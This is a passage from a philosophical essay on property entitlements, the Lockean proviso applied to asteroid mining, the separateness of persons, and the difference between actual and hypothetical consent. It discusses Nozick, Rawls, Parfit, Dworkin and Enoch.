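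Ana could have a standing entitlement on either theory. For Nozick, it comes from the founder's title, and for Rawls, from a legal system that allows founders to set up trusts. Neither theory allows the trustee to reduce it on the grounds that she has changed her mind about T1. The theories disagree about whether the legislature may tax Ana's future payments to benefit the poor. It may be entitled to do so on Rawls's view, but on Nozick's it would be taking what is hers.

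### Waldron on changed circumstances

Even a justly acquired title can weaken. Nozick imagines a man who owns one of several water holes in a desert. If all the others dry up through no fault of his, he may no longer charge whatever he likes for water. On Nozick's view, this limit was part of his title from the beginning, so the emergency does not override any right he had. Presumably, then, thirsty people who drink his water owe him no apology.

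The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992). He describes several groups living on a savanna, each with its own water hole. While water is plentiful, one group unjustly forces another to share its hole. Then a drought dries up every other hole. The intruders would now have a right to share the remaining one even if they had never come before, so their presence is no longer an injustice. Waldron says that circumstances have superseded the injustice. He has in mind land that settlers took from indigenous peoples, where populations and ways of life have since changed enormously. He does not claim that present holdings of such land are therefore just.

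Supersession means that a person can lose an entitlement without selling it or giving it up. A famine might justify diverting Ana's payments by reducing what she has a claim to, so that the diversion infringes no claim and nobody has to repay her. But the drought changes how much water there is and who needs it. If the water had stayed plentiful and the intruders had merely been converted to a theory of common ownership, their presence would have remained unjust. T1's share, by contrast, falls when Cora reads an argument, even though the needs of the poor and of future people haven't changed. The drought also doesn't cancel what the intruders owe for the months before it.

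The doctrine has the awkward consequence that circumstances may come to excuse people who hold on to stolen land for long enough, and their attachment to the land will also have grown. In *The Normative Resilience of Property*, Waldron describes a farmer in the Taranaki region of New Zealand whose family has held land from the Crown for generations. It then emerges that the Crown obtained the land from its original inhabitants through gravely irregular transactions. Waldron notices that people who think a system of property is unjust may still call it dishonest to take things from owners under it. This is unusual, since people who reject an official religion don't go on calling its opponents heretics.

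Part of the explanation is that owners form expectations whether or not their titles are just. Jeremy Bentham suggested giving a hungry child a cake and making him hand part of it back, then on another day giving him a cake the size of the part he had kept and letting him eat it undisturbed. The child would enjoy the smaller cake more. Waldron concludes that because property is so resilient, it can do more harm if it is unjust, and the people who introduce it need a stronger justification at the start. He does not think that the owners' expectations vindicate unjust property.

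### A first arrival in space

Almost everything beyond Earth is still unowned. Nozick thinks theories of distribution usually go wrong by treating goods as if they had appeared from nowhere, when people made them and already have titles to them. But he allows that these theories may be useful for goods that really do appear that way. Unclaimed asteroids come close, so patterned principles are more plausible for them than for Chamberlain's earnings.

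In John Locke's theory, which Nozick takes as his model, a person comes to own an unowned thing by mixing her labour with it. Nozick asks whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars would then own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asks why mixing labour with a thing should mean gaining the thing rather than losing the labour, since pouring his can of tomato juice into the sea would not make him the owner of the sea.

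Whichever way labour creates a title, Locke adds the condition that there must be "enough and as good left in common for others", now known as the Lockean proviso. Read strictly, the proviso may rule out permanent property altogether. The last appropriator harms the next person by leaving her nothing worth taking, so his appropriation is not allowed. But then the appropriator before him took the last thing that anyone could permissibly take, and so harmed him. The same reasoning applies to each earlier appropriator, back to the first.

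Nozick avoids this by weakening the proviso. An appropriation may deprive others of the chance to appropriate something, as long as losing the liberty to use it doesn't leave them worse off overall. Benefits from trade and greater productivity count toward how well off they are, and the appropriator can compensate anyone who would otherwise be worse off. The proviso also applies to later purchases, so a person may not buy up all the world's drinking water, even from people who acquired it innocently.

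Left-libertarians, including Steiner and Michael Otsuka, agree with Nozick that people own themselves but hold that everyone has an equal claim to natural resources. In Otsuka's version, a person may take resources only if she leaves enough for everyone else to take an equally advantageous share. In another version, which traces back to Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice* (1797), she may take more if she pays the others rent for the unimproved resource.

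Suppose Dara is one of ten people and has the only spaceship. She reaches an asteroid belt that, before anyone improves it, is worth 1,000 units to people able to mine it. If everyone could use the belt but nobody could own any of it, each of the other nine would eventually get 2 units' worth of use. On the strict reading of Locke's proviso, she can't claim the whole belt, because that leaves nothing for the others. On Nozick's version, she can if each of them ends up with at least 2 units' worth of benefit, which cheaper metal might provide without any payment. On an equal-share view, she may keep 100 units' worth and owes the other nine 900 in total. If her mining then raises the belt's value to 1,500, she also keeps the extra 500.

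Nozick's proviso thus protects people least when they are furthest behind. If the other nine could never have reached the belt, they lose nothing by Dara's claim and she owes them nothing. Whether this is acceptable depends on the baseline. Nozick's baseline is roughly how people would fare without private ownership, and he admits that specifying it needs more work than he gives it. Crooked Timber argues that his case fails if the baseline is the status quo. The equal-share view also has a measurement problem. Dara may say that the belt was worthless until she built a ship, and nobody else would bid in an auction on the day she landed. To reach the figure of 1,000, defenders of equal shares have to count what the belt will be worth when others can mine it.

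### What space law allows

Dara could not get legal title to the belt today. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined, lets every state explore and use outer space but forbids any state to appropriate any part of it by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. States must also authorise and supervise their companies' activities there. So no government can grant Dara the belt, and most commentators think she can't acquire it without a government's grant.

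The treaty has no explicit rule about extracted material. A 2015 United States law allows American citizens to own, use and sell resources they obtain in space, though it disclaims sovereignty over the bodies the resources come from. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. The signatories of the Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. Defenders of these rules compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water.

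The Moon Agreement of 1979, by contrast, makes the natural resources of the Moon and other bodies in the solar system the common heritage of mankind. Its parties commit to setting up an international regime for sharing the benefits when mining is about to become feasible. But fewer than twenty states belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

A national law can give a miner a claim that courts in her own country will enforce, but it can't by itself impose a duty on everyone else. The fishing comparison also holds only if the sea is still there after the catch. If Dara could take a whole asteroid apart, she would own all of its material without ever having owned the asteroid.

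### Equal shares, existing wealth and first possession

Recent writing about the long-term future describes versions of three possible divisions, as scenarios rather than draft laws. Forethought's million galaxy owners have equal shares. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario in which shares follow present wealth. In *How to Make the Future Better*, the technological leader acquires resources by first possession. If Dara already owns 55% of the group's wealth and the others own 5% each, the three rules divide the belt's 1,000 units as follows.

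| Rule | Dara | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares per person | 100 | 100 |
| Shares following existing wealth | 550 | 50 |
| First possession, with Nozick's proviso | 982 | 2 |

The argument for first possession is that somebody has to build the ship, and may not do so without a reward. But the reward only needs to be large enough to persuade them. If Dara would have gone for 150 units, this argument doesn't justify the other 832. First possession also encourages a race, in which competitors spend resources to arrive a little earlier than each other.

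Shares that follow existing wealth have the weakest support in Nozick's theory, although people might expect a libertarian to favour them. Owning a house or a company does not give someone title to an asteroid they have never touched. Dividing the asteroid by existing wealth would also extend the effects of every unrectified theft in today's holdings to a much larger stock of goods. Advocates may say that the rich would otherwise block any agreement, but that is an argument from bargaining power. An auction is different, even though the rich might win most of the lots, because the nine could share the proceeds equally with Dara.

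An equal division seems the most natural one for goods that nobody made. But it requires a decision about who counts, and the Chamberlain argument applies to it as soon as people begin to trade. Each of the nine might sell Dara their share for a seat on her ship, and their children would then be born into a belt that she owned. If the equal division was only a starting point, it gives the children no ground for complaint. Otsuka would reject this, because he requires each generation to leave the next at least as good an opportunity to own resources as the first generation had. Under that rule, the nine would never have held unconditional titles, so they could not have sold them to Dara.

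## The separateness of persons

Rawls and Nozick would disagree about taxing Ana, but they rejected utilitarianism for much the same reason. Utilitarians hold that people should bring about the greatest total well-being, whoever gets it. Both men replied that this ignores the separateness of persons, the idea that one person's gain doesn't make up for another person's loss. The idea may also explain why Cora can move 15 units away from T1 even though the trustee may not withhold 15 units from Ana, since T1 isn't a person and has no losses to make up for.

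Steuwer (2020) introduces the idea in *One-by-One* with a case adapted from Thomas Nagel. A disabled child is in pain, and the only treatment is in the city. If the family moves, he will lose his friends and the countryside that gives him some relief, but he will be better off in the long run. His parents may move if his gains outweigh his losses. If his healthy sister would bear the losses instead, the decision is harder, and the parents can't make it just by subtracting her losses from his gains. Steuwer thinks they may move even if she would lose somewhat more than he would gain, so respect for separateness doesn't always favour the person who would bear the loss.

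### From Gauthier to Nozick

Philosophers made this complaint before it had a name. In 1758, Richard Price asked how, if happiness were the only standard of justice, making many beings miserable so that a greater number could be happy would differ from giving one being more enjoyment than suffering. In 1926, R. B. Perry explained the complaint by arguing that a person can settle a conflict among her own interests by treating each as a means to one overarching end, but that if she does this with somebody else's interests, she treats him as a mere means.

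David Gauthier's *Practical Reasoning* (1963) was among the first books to appeal explicitly to the separateness of persons. A prudent person wants her own greatest satisfaction overall, so it doesn't matter to her which of her desires provides it. Gauthier argued that anyone who reasons this way about everybody's desires treats them as belonging to a super-person, and no such person exists. Utilitarians can fairly reply that they never supposed there was such a person.

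Rawls worked on the objection in the same years and published its famous version in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He describes an impartial spectator who imagines being in everyone's position, so that advantages in one position cancel disadvantages in another. A society that follows the spectator chooses as a single person would. Rawls concludes, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

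Steuwer finds two objections here. The first is to arguing for utilitarianism by merging everyone into a single chooser. The second is to the utilitarian principle itself, whatever the argument for it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick could accept the first objection without the second. He thought the distinction between persons was fundamental and denied that extending self-interest to other people was enough to justify utilitarianism, but he believed the theory had other support.

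In 1958, Rawls had made what looks like the opposite complaint, that utilitarians treat people as too separate, assigning them benefits and burdens without ultimately caring whether one is another's trustee, friend or creditor. The two complaints fit together if part of what matters about separate people is that they can make claims on each other.

Nagel made these claims central in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He argued that treating several people's interests as if they belonged to one person distorts their competing claims. He also used this point to criticize Rawls, who asks what principles people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Someone with an equal chance of losing 10 or gaining 12 might accept the gamble, since the average gain is 1. But if one person will lose 10 while another gains 12, the loss falls on an actual person and is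 more than a possible outcome that the other person avoided.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick draws the most severe conclusion, that nobody may force a person to make a sacrifice for the benefit of others. He argues this because he denies that there is any social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good. When one man is used to benefit others, all that happens is that he is used and they benefit, and he gets no larger good in return.

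### Distinct subjects, compensation and justification

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "the separateness of persons". On the weakest reading, persons are distinct subjects, and nobody has both Ana's experiences and Ben's. On another, a gain to one of them does not compensate the other for a loss. On a third, whoever makes a decision affecting them owes each of them a justification. The plans below show how much the readings differ. The figures are units of well-being, everyone starts equally well off, and each plan produces a total gain of 2.

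| Plan | Does anyone come out 2 ahead? | Is Ana's loss made good? | Largest individual loss if the plan goes ahead | Largest individual loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Ana loses 10 now and gains 12 later | Yes, Ana | Yes | None overall | Ana forgoes 2 |
| B: Ana loses 10 and Ben gains 12 | No | No | Ana loses 10 | Ben forgoes 12 |
| C: Ana loses 10 and twelve others gain 1 each | No | No | Ana loses 10 | Each of the twelve forgoes 1 |

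If persons are merely distinct subjects, all three plans may be permissible. This reading does rule out describing the gain of 2 in plans B and C as a gain to someone, because it is only a sum and nobody's life goes better by that amount. C. S. Lewis similarly pointed out that when two people have equally bad toothaches, neither suffers a pain twice as bad. He concluded that the most one person can suffer is all the suffering there could be in the universe. That doesn't follow, since two toothaches can be worse than one even if nobody feels both.

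Recognising people as distinct subjects also rules out a kind of indifference. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *The Separateness of Persons* (2012), imagines Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same either way, so she does not care which one she saves. Her choice may be permissible, but she is treating the two people as interchangeable, like banknotes of the same value.

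On the compensation reading, no one may tell Ana, under plan B or C, that she has got her 10 units back. It is less clear whether this reading also rules out the plans themselves. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, separates the claim that a benefit to Ben can't compensate Ana from the claim that it can't morally outweigh her loss. He thinks the first claim is clearly true, apart from special cases such as Ana wanting Ben to have the benefit. But outweighing, unlike compensation, doesn't require that the person who loses also gets the benefit. If nothing could outweigh an uncompensated loss, morality could never require Ana to lose 1 unit to spare Ben a loss of 1,000, which few people would accept.

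On the justification reading, the decision-maker must consider the plans from each person's point of view, one at a time. Nagel suggested choosing the option that is least unacceptable to the person to whom it is most unacceptable, though he doubted that this was a complete solution. If we measure unacceptability by the size of the loss, plan B goes ahead because Ben would forgo 12 without it and Ana would lose only 10 with it. Plan C does not, because nobody would forgo more than 1 without it. Plan C would still be forbidden if a million people gained 1 each, which some critics find absurd. Steuwer takes a middle position, holding that many weaker claims can together outweigh a stronger one if they aren't trivial by comparison.

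### Does shifting a theory's share need anyone's leave?

An argument from separateness to a difference between persons and theories could run as follows:

1. Balancing gains and losses within one life is permissible because the same person bears both.
2. Balancing across lives lacks that excuse.
3. When Cora shifts part of T1's hedging share to T2, she takes nothing from a separate subject.
4. So she needs nobody's leave.

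The premise about a single life needs qualifying. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a chapter on the website Utilitarianism.net, gives the usual example of visiting the dentist, which is prudent because a little unpleasantness now prevents greater harm later. But a stranger who drags Ana to the dentist wrongs her even if her teeth are better for it. The fact that the harm and the benefit both fall within her life excuses the trade only when she makes it herself or when someone with the authority to make it for her, such as a parent, does so. Harms and benefits within a life also don't always simply add up. John Findlay pointed out in 1961 that a bad last day can spoil a holiday in a way that a bad first day does not.

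Even with these qualifications, the premise doesn't describe Cora. Neither health care nor the protection of future generations is a benefit to her, so she isn't accepting a loss to herself for the sake of a later gain. A trade can escape the objection from separateness either because the same subject both loses and gains or because no subject loses. If Cora's shift escapes it, it does so for the second reason, since there is no subject on T1's side to lose anything.

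Balancing across lives lacks the excuse that Ana has at the dentist's, but it may have others. Plan B might be justifiable to Ana because Ben would otherwise lose more, but owing her a justification is different from needing her permission. So separateness can't by itself explain why the trustee needs Ana's permission to pay her 15 units instead of 30. The trustee needs it because of her claim and her immunity, and a person with no share in the trust would be just as separate but would have neither.

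The premise about T1 is more secure. The philosopher John Taurek remarked that if Michelangelo's *Pietà* loses an arm, that is a loss of something, whereas if a person loses an arm, it is a loss to someone. A fall in T1's share doesn't even damage an object, since T1 is as true or false as before. A cow is more separate than T1. Steuwer thinks it would be wrong to kill one cow to make the rest of the herd slightly more comfortable, because a cow has a point of view, even though nobody can justify the decision to her.

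A theory-agent has a point of view only within the bargaining model. Rawls accused utilitarians of fusing many real people into one imaginary chooser, whereas the bargaining model divides one real chooser into several imaginary people. That can be a useful way of thinking, but it can't create anyone Cora must answer to. In Perry's terms, she may subordinate both theories' shares to her single aim of acting rightly.

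The conclusion is still too broad. The patients who would have received the health care are separate subjects, whatever Cora may owe them, and if she has promised a clinic its next 15 units, she needs the clinic's permission to spend them elsewhere. The argument supports only the conclusion that she doesn't need T1's permission.

### Parfit's challenge

Parfit attacks the importance that the argument gives to the boundaries of a life. On what he calls the Simple View, being the same person over time is a deep further fact, which either holds completely or doesn't hold at all. Parfit defends the Complex View, now called reductionism, on which being the same person consists only in continuities of body and mind, much as a nation's survival consists in continuities of its people and political system. A historian who knows how far the Norman Conquest weakened these continuities has nothing left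 to discover about whether the old nation survived.

He then imagines a child undergoing hardship, either for his own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to someone else. Most people think only the hardship for someone else's benefit could be unfair. On the Complex View, the child's identity with the adult is less deep than they assume, and his psychological connections to that adult weaken during adolescence. It may therefore seem less important that he will be the one who benefits.

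The Complex View could lead us to extend fairness into single lives, and say that it is unfair to burden a child for the sake of his adult self, or to give fairness less weight everywhere. Parfit thinks it may support both changes, but supports the second more strongly. Utilitarians may therefore be regarding each person as less unified than most people suppose, rather than treating humanity as one person. The question of who suffers then becomes more like the question of when. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes utilitarianism more plausible, not that it entails it.

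To support the comparison with nations, Parfit supposes that we can relieve more suffering by helping one person, but that another person has suffered more in the past. Some people would help the one with the worse past. Hardly anyone would accept more suffering overall to even out the histories of two nations, one of which had suffered more in earlier centuries. But the people who suffered in those centuries are dead, and helping their descendants does nothing for the dead. The person with the worse past is still here to receive help. Parfit could answer that the person who suffered is still here only to some degree, though if she suffered last year, the degree is high.

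In *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, Steuwer (2020) grants Parfit's account of identity but rejects the moral conclusion. He distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links such as memories and intentions, and it fades over the years. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links, so it can hold between a child and the old woman she becomes, even if the woman remembers nothing of her childhood. Steuwer thinks continuity is what matters for a person's concern about her own future. If she learns that she will develop Alzheimer's disease and then be tortured, the expected memory loss gives her no less reason to dread the torture. Different people don't share memories or intentions from the inside at all, so they remain separate even if the connections within each person's life are weak.

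Susan Wolf, Robert Adams and Mark Johnston reply that people matter to them no less now that they have stopped believing in the deep further fact. Johnston adds that Parfit seems to reason from the unimportance of the parts to the unimportance of the whole. If that were a good argument and everything consisted of particles, nothing would matter, since particles don't matter by themselves. Steuwer's example is the *Mona Lisa*, which is only pigment and oil on a poplar panel. Parfit answers with an example about the definition of death. If we know exactly which of a patient's functions have stopped, whether to call her dead is only a question about words, and what matters morally is which functions have stopped.

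So the dispute depends partly on whether persons are more like the painting or more like the definition. Broome, arguing on Parfit's side, compares one person's life with two shorter lives that match its first and second halves, and doubts that the world with the single life contains more value. Steuwer replies that if we cut the life into moments, nobody lasts long enough to complete a project, so the relations between the parts must matter. This shows that a valuable life needs some length, but it doesn't show much about Broome's original case, in which each person still has half a lifetime.

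If Parfit is right, reductionism might weaken Ana's protection against balancing, but it can't extend any protection to a theory. He suggests that a utilitarian would describe the morally relevant facts without mentioning persons, as a gain, a loss and another gain. Ana's loss of 10 would still be on that list. When Cora reduces T1's share, any losses on the list belong to patients, not T1.

### The consequentialist reply

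Consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, can also accept that persons are separate and deny that this counts against their view. Chappell argues that critics confuse two properties of value. Values are commensurable if we can weigh them against each other, and fungible if a gain in one cancels a loss in the other and leaves nothing to regret. A utilitarian can think that Ben's 12 outweighs Ana's 10 and still regret Ana's loss for her sake, just as Connie ought to feel torn between the two victims.

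Steuwer objects that the same is true of great paintings. It might be right to sacrifice one Monet to save five equally great Magrittes, and it would be appropriate to regret losing the Monet. If separateness required only regret, it would give people no more protection than paintings have. The objection is fair, but it assumes that separateness should affect which acts are permissible, which Chappell disputes.

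Alastair Norcross complains that critics of consequentialism often make the charge but rarely explain it. In *Two dogmas of deontology* (2009), he divides it into a rejection of axiological aggregation and a rejection of deontic aggregation. The axiological question about plan C is whether twelve gains of 1 and a loss of 10 add up to a better outcome. The deontic question is whether the gains can make it permissible to impose the loss. Someone could accept that plan C makes the world better and still think it wrong to carry it out. The fact that Ana and the twelve are different people doesn't by itself answer either question.

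Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, argues that a utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off is compatible with separateness. Suppose Ana is worse off than the others, and gains and losses to her count one and a half times as much. Plan C then scores 12 − 15 = −3, so it doesn't go ahead. But if sixteen people gain 1 each instead of twelve, the score is 16 − 15 = 1, and it does. With priority, others must gain more in total to outweigh Ana's loss, but they still can. This will satisfy people who worry about unequal outcomes, but not those who think that no number of such small gains could justify Ana's loss to her.

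Brink (2020) later adds, in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, that consequentialists can count fair distribution as good in itself, and that separateness raises questions about aggregation without resolving them. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the separateness of persons*, considers several interpretations of separateness and concludes that none of them gives a reason to reject aggregation. Chappell's *Separate people have independent value* has since gone further, arguing that to fully respect separateness, we must think five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one, because each victim matters independently. This is persuasive when the harms are equal, but it leaves open whether many small benefits can outweigh one person's torture.

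Fischer argues in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons* that existing versions of the objection are too easy for consequentialists to answer, because they attack parts of the theory that can be amended. Brink, for example, amends it by adding priority for the worse off. Fischer proposes a stronger version that starts from the way consequentialists determine how to act. If some such version succeeds, the boundary between Ana and Ben limits what others may do to them. Otherwise, the boundary still exists, but the limits need some other defence, such as the claims that the founder's gift created.

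### The size and length of a share

Rawls and Nozick both start from the separateness of persons but arrive at very different theories of property. Matt Zwolinski's *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the difference to their views of what is morally significant about being a person. The premise they share doesn't determine whether Ana's share should follow the founder's gift or a law designed to benefit the worst off. Ana and Ben would be just as separate if the founder had given her 10% and him 90% instead of 60% and 40%.

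Separateness doesn't determine how long a share lasts either. The founder could have ended the trust after the first instalment, and Ana would have been owed nothing beyond her 30 units. He could also have provided for a review every five years, with the larger share going to whoever was poorer. Ana might lose money in a review, but the trustee could justify the result to her by citing Ben's greater need and the terms on which she received her share. Under the actual deed, the trustee could not justify a loss to Ana by pointing out that Ben would enjoy the money more.

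A permanent share would also need to be justified. If Dara and her heirs kept the asteroid belt forever, everyone born without a part of it would be a separate person, and her heirs' gains would not compensate any of them for their losses.

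## Actual consent and hypothetical consent

The simplest way to justify a division to someone who does badly out of it is to point out that she agreed to it. The bargaining model of moral uncertainty seems to offer a similar justification to theories that do badly, because its theory-agents also reach agreements.

The case of the two wills, in which either Ana or Ben owns the whole fund of 100 units, shows what agreement can do for people. On Monday, everyone's credence that Ana's will is genuine is 0.6, and a court will decide on Wednesday. If they wait for the ruling, Ana's expected share is 60 units and Ben's is 40. Neither likes to gamble, so they sign a settlement that gives them those amounts whatever the court decides. On Tuesday, a handwriting test lowers everyone's credence to 0.3, but on Wednesday the court finds for Ana. She would have received all 100 units without the settlement,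 but because she signed it, Ben gets 40 of them.

### How actual consent binds

Consent is a power in Hohfeld's sense. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, points out that consent can make an otherwise impermissible act permissible, such as using someone's property, and that related acts such as promises and contracts can create duties. By signing, Ana gives Ben a claim to 40 units that she can't later cancel. His 40% began as a credence that his will was the genuine one, but after Monday it no longer changes with that credence. He can't demand 70 units when the test favours him, and he keeps his 40 when the court rules against him.

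The agreement counts in addition to whatever reasons Ana had for making it. Ronald Dworkin observes in *The Original Position* (1973) that even if a person miscalculated her interests when she signed a contract, the contract is a strong reason for thinking it fair to hold her to it.

Consent has this effect only under certain conditions, one of which concerns information. Ana didn't know which will was genuine, but neither did Ben, and they were trading that risk. It would be different if Ben had already seen the result of the handwriting test and hidden it from her. People often say that consent requires information because ignorance makes a decision less autonomous. Taylor denies this in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*. If Taylor is right, the fault in Ana's consent in that case would have to be something else, perhaps that Ben misled her.

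Ana must also have signed freely, which a threat would prevent but hard bargaining would not. Dworkin describes a card player who accepts a rule he dislikes rather than miss the game, and thinks the player could not complain of duress afterwards. Finally, Ana must be competent. David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), assumes that consent has no authority unless the person has reached the use of reason.

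Even when consent is valid, people can give away only what is theirs to give. Ana and Ben can divide the fund because one of them owns it, even though neither knows which. Two of Dara's nine companions could not divide the asteroid belt by signing a similar paper, because the other eight people would have given up nothing. So consent mostly rearranges claims that people already have.

### How little consent there is

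John Locke held that nobody can be subject to a government without her own consent. Governments rarely ask for it, so he relied on tacit consent, which he thought people give by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or merely travelling on its roads. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, classes tacit consent as a kind of actual consent rather than hypothetical consent. A person gives it through what she does, such as accepting benefits.

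Hume replied that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even the Revolution of 1688, he wrote, changed only the royal succession, and a majority of seven hundred people decided that change for nearly ten million. He also denied that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that people can consent only to what they think depends on their choice, and most think they were born owing allegiance. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving. Hume compared the claim that this peasant consents by staying to the claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

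The contemporary philosopher A. John Simmons accepts that silence can be consent. If the chair of a company's board proposes moving a meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the silent members have agreed. Their silence counts as consent because they knew what she was asking, had time to speak and would have lost little by objecting. A country's residents are rarely in that position, so Simmons concludes that very few people have consented to their government. Edmundson (2011) calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent".

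Property has the same problem. Nobody asked Ana's neighbours whether they would accept a duty to leave her money alone, or whether the founder of a trust should be able to impose such a duty on them. If standing entitlements required the actual consent of everyone they bind, there would be almost none. Hume himself concluded, more mildly, that consent is the best foundation a government can have, but is so rare that governments must also have some other foundation.

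Agreements also lose their signatories as people die. Hume notes that if each human generation replaced the last all at once, as happens with silkworms, each could choose its own government. But people are born and die every hour, and those not yet born can't consent.

### The painting

Rawls deals with the shortage of consent by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society, or even their talents and tastes. He calls this situation the original position, and argues that people in it would choose extensive political liberty for everyone and his difference principle.

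Dworkin grants, for the sake of argument, that they would choose this, and asks why it should matter to anybody else. He says a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker sort of contract. Suppose that on Monday the owner of a painting doesn't know what it is worth and would accept $100 for it. On Tuesday she learns that it is valuable. If somebody had bought it on Monday, she would have lost it. But nobody did, and a court can't fairly make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have accepted that price on Monday.

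If Ana and Ben had never met on Monday, Ben would be in the position of the disappointed buyer. Signing would have been in Ana's antecedent interest, Dworkin's term for what it makes sense to do given what one knows at the time. By Wednesday, it is no longer in her interest at all. Dworkin compares this to a bet on a longshot. The bettor might happily have sold her ticket before the race for twice what she paid, but nobody may take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win.

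Another difficulty for Ben is that he and Ana would have agreed to different terms on different days. After Tuesday's test they would have settled on 30 units for her and 70 for him, and after the ruling she would have had no reason to give him anything. A signed agreement would settle which day's terms apply, but without one, Ben has to explain why Monday is the right day if he wants to rely on Monday's terms. Showing that they would have agreed on Monday doesn't explain that.

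A defender of Rawls might justify ignorance in the original position by saying that it stops people from bargaining for principles that unfairly favour themselves. Dworkin replies that ignorance also makes people cautious, which leads them to choose Rawls's principles. If less cautious principles are obviously unfair, we can reject them for that reason without imagining a contract. If they aren't, then making people ignorant does more than exclude unfair bargaining, and someone who knows she is talented can ask why she should accept what she would have chosen without that knowledge.

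Dworkin thinks hypothetical consent is sometimes relevant. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may give him a transfusion if there is every reason to think he would agree. If the man later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor, it still matters that he would have agreed at the time. His will already favoured the transfusion when the doctor gave it, whereas the buyer wants to use the owner's attitudes on Monday to justify taking the painting on Wednesday.

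### What would make the principles just?

Appeals to hypothetical agreement can also draw attention to a reason. Dworkin imagines two poker players who discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, and the other refuses because she is about to win. He tells her that she would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed it beforehand. She isn't bound by an agreement she never made, but his point is that the solution is so plainly fair that only someone holding her cards would reject it. Rawls defends the original position similarly, saying that his readers accept its conditions or could come to accept them on reflection. On this reading, hypothetical agreement can show that a division is reasonable, but other considerations make it reasonable.

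Stark thinks the reading is wrong about Rawls. People might choose principles because the principles are just, in which case the choice is only a sign that they are just, or the principles might be just because people would choose them under fair conditions. She attributes the second view to Rawls, and on that view there is no independent standard for the agreement to reveal. The argument for it starts from the equal standing of persons, which requires a justification that each person has reason to accept. People disagree too much about morality for any one moral theory to provide that justification, so it has to come from what suitably idealised people would choose.

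She agrees with Dworkin, however, that hypothetical consent doesn't license anyone to use force. If a man weeds her garden without asking and then demands $25 because she would have agreed to pay it, he has no right to the money. In her view, political principles can be justified before anyone has a duty to obey them. That duty must have a separate source, and she points out that Rawls provides one in the natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us. Hypothetical consent could therefore help make an allocation binding, but only once an actual institution has adopted the allocation.

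How plausible this is depends on what is being divided. The fund already belongs to whoever the genuine will names, so how idealised heirs would divide it is irrelevant. No document assigns the asteroid belt to anybody, so the choice people would make under fair conditions may be the best available account of what makes a division of it just. But enforcing that division against Dara would still require a further argument.

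### Enoch on autonomy

Enoch starts from two reasons for dismissing hypothetical consent. The first is Dworkin's, that a power has no effect unless someone uses it. A thirsty person gains nothing from water that would have been there under other conditions. The second is that the consent seems to do no work:

1. Giving the unconscious patient a transfusion is permissible because she would consent.
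2. She would consent because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because of those underlying reasons.
4. So her hypothetical consent does nothing to justify it.

Enoch accepts the first three steps of the argument but thinks the fourth doesn't follow. Chemical facts hold because of physical ones, but a substance's solubility in water can explain a biological effect better than its exact physical structure does, if other soluble substances would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might have consented from fear of death, love of life or a desire to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in each case, the explanation may be that she would have consented, which is what the cases share.

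This leaves room for hypothetical consent without showing that it ever matters. To show that it sometimes does, Enoch asks why actual consent matters. In later work, he bases its importance on autonomy, in which he finds two concerns. Non-alienation is being able to live by one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say about certain things.

His examples distinguish the two. One unconscious patient would refuse a transfusion because she is a Christian Scientist and, in Enoch's story, has a deep religious objection to it. Another would refuse only because he is afraid of needles, a fear he would like to be rid of. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the second patient and at least more troubling to treat the first, because treating her goes against a commitment that is part of who she is. Sovereignty is at stake when Enoch asks his daughter for the salt and she keeps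 it from him for the sake of his health. He has no deep commitment to salt, but it is his dinner, and what he would have decided under better conditions has no bearing on whether she should pass it.

So hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation, but never the concern for sovereignty. Enoch concludes that it can't justify political authority. A dictator who governed exactly in line with his subjects' deepest values would still be a dictator. Enoch also suggests that contracts are mainly about sovereignty. On this account, Ana's hypothetical signature gives Ben no claim to 40 units, because she has the right to decide what happens to her money. Her hypothetical signature could matter if she fell into a coma and someone else had to manage her 100 units. Her commitment to T1 would then be a good reason to spend on health care, but the manager would be doing so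 out of respect for her, and no clinic would acquire a claim to the money.

### Estlund on refusing wrongly

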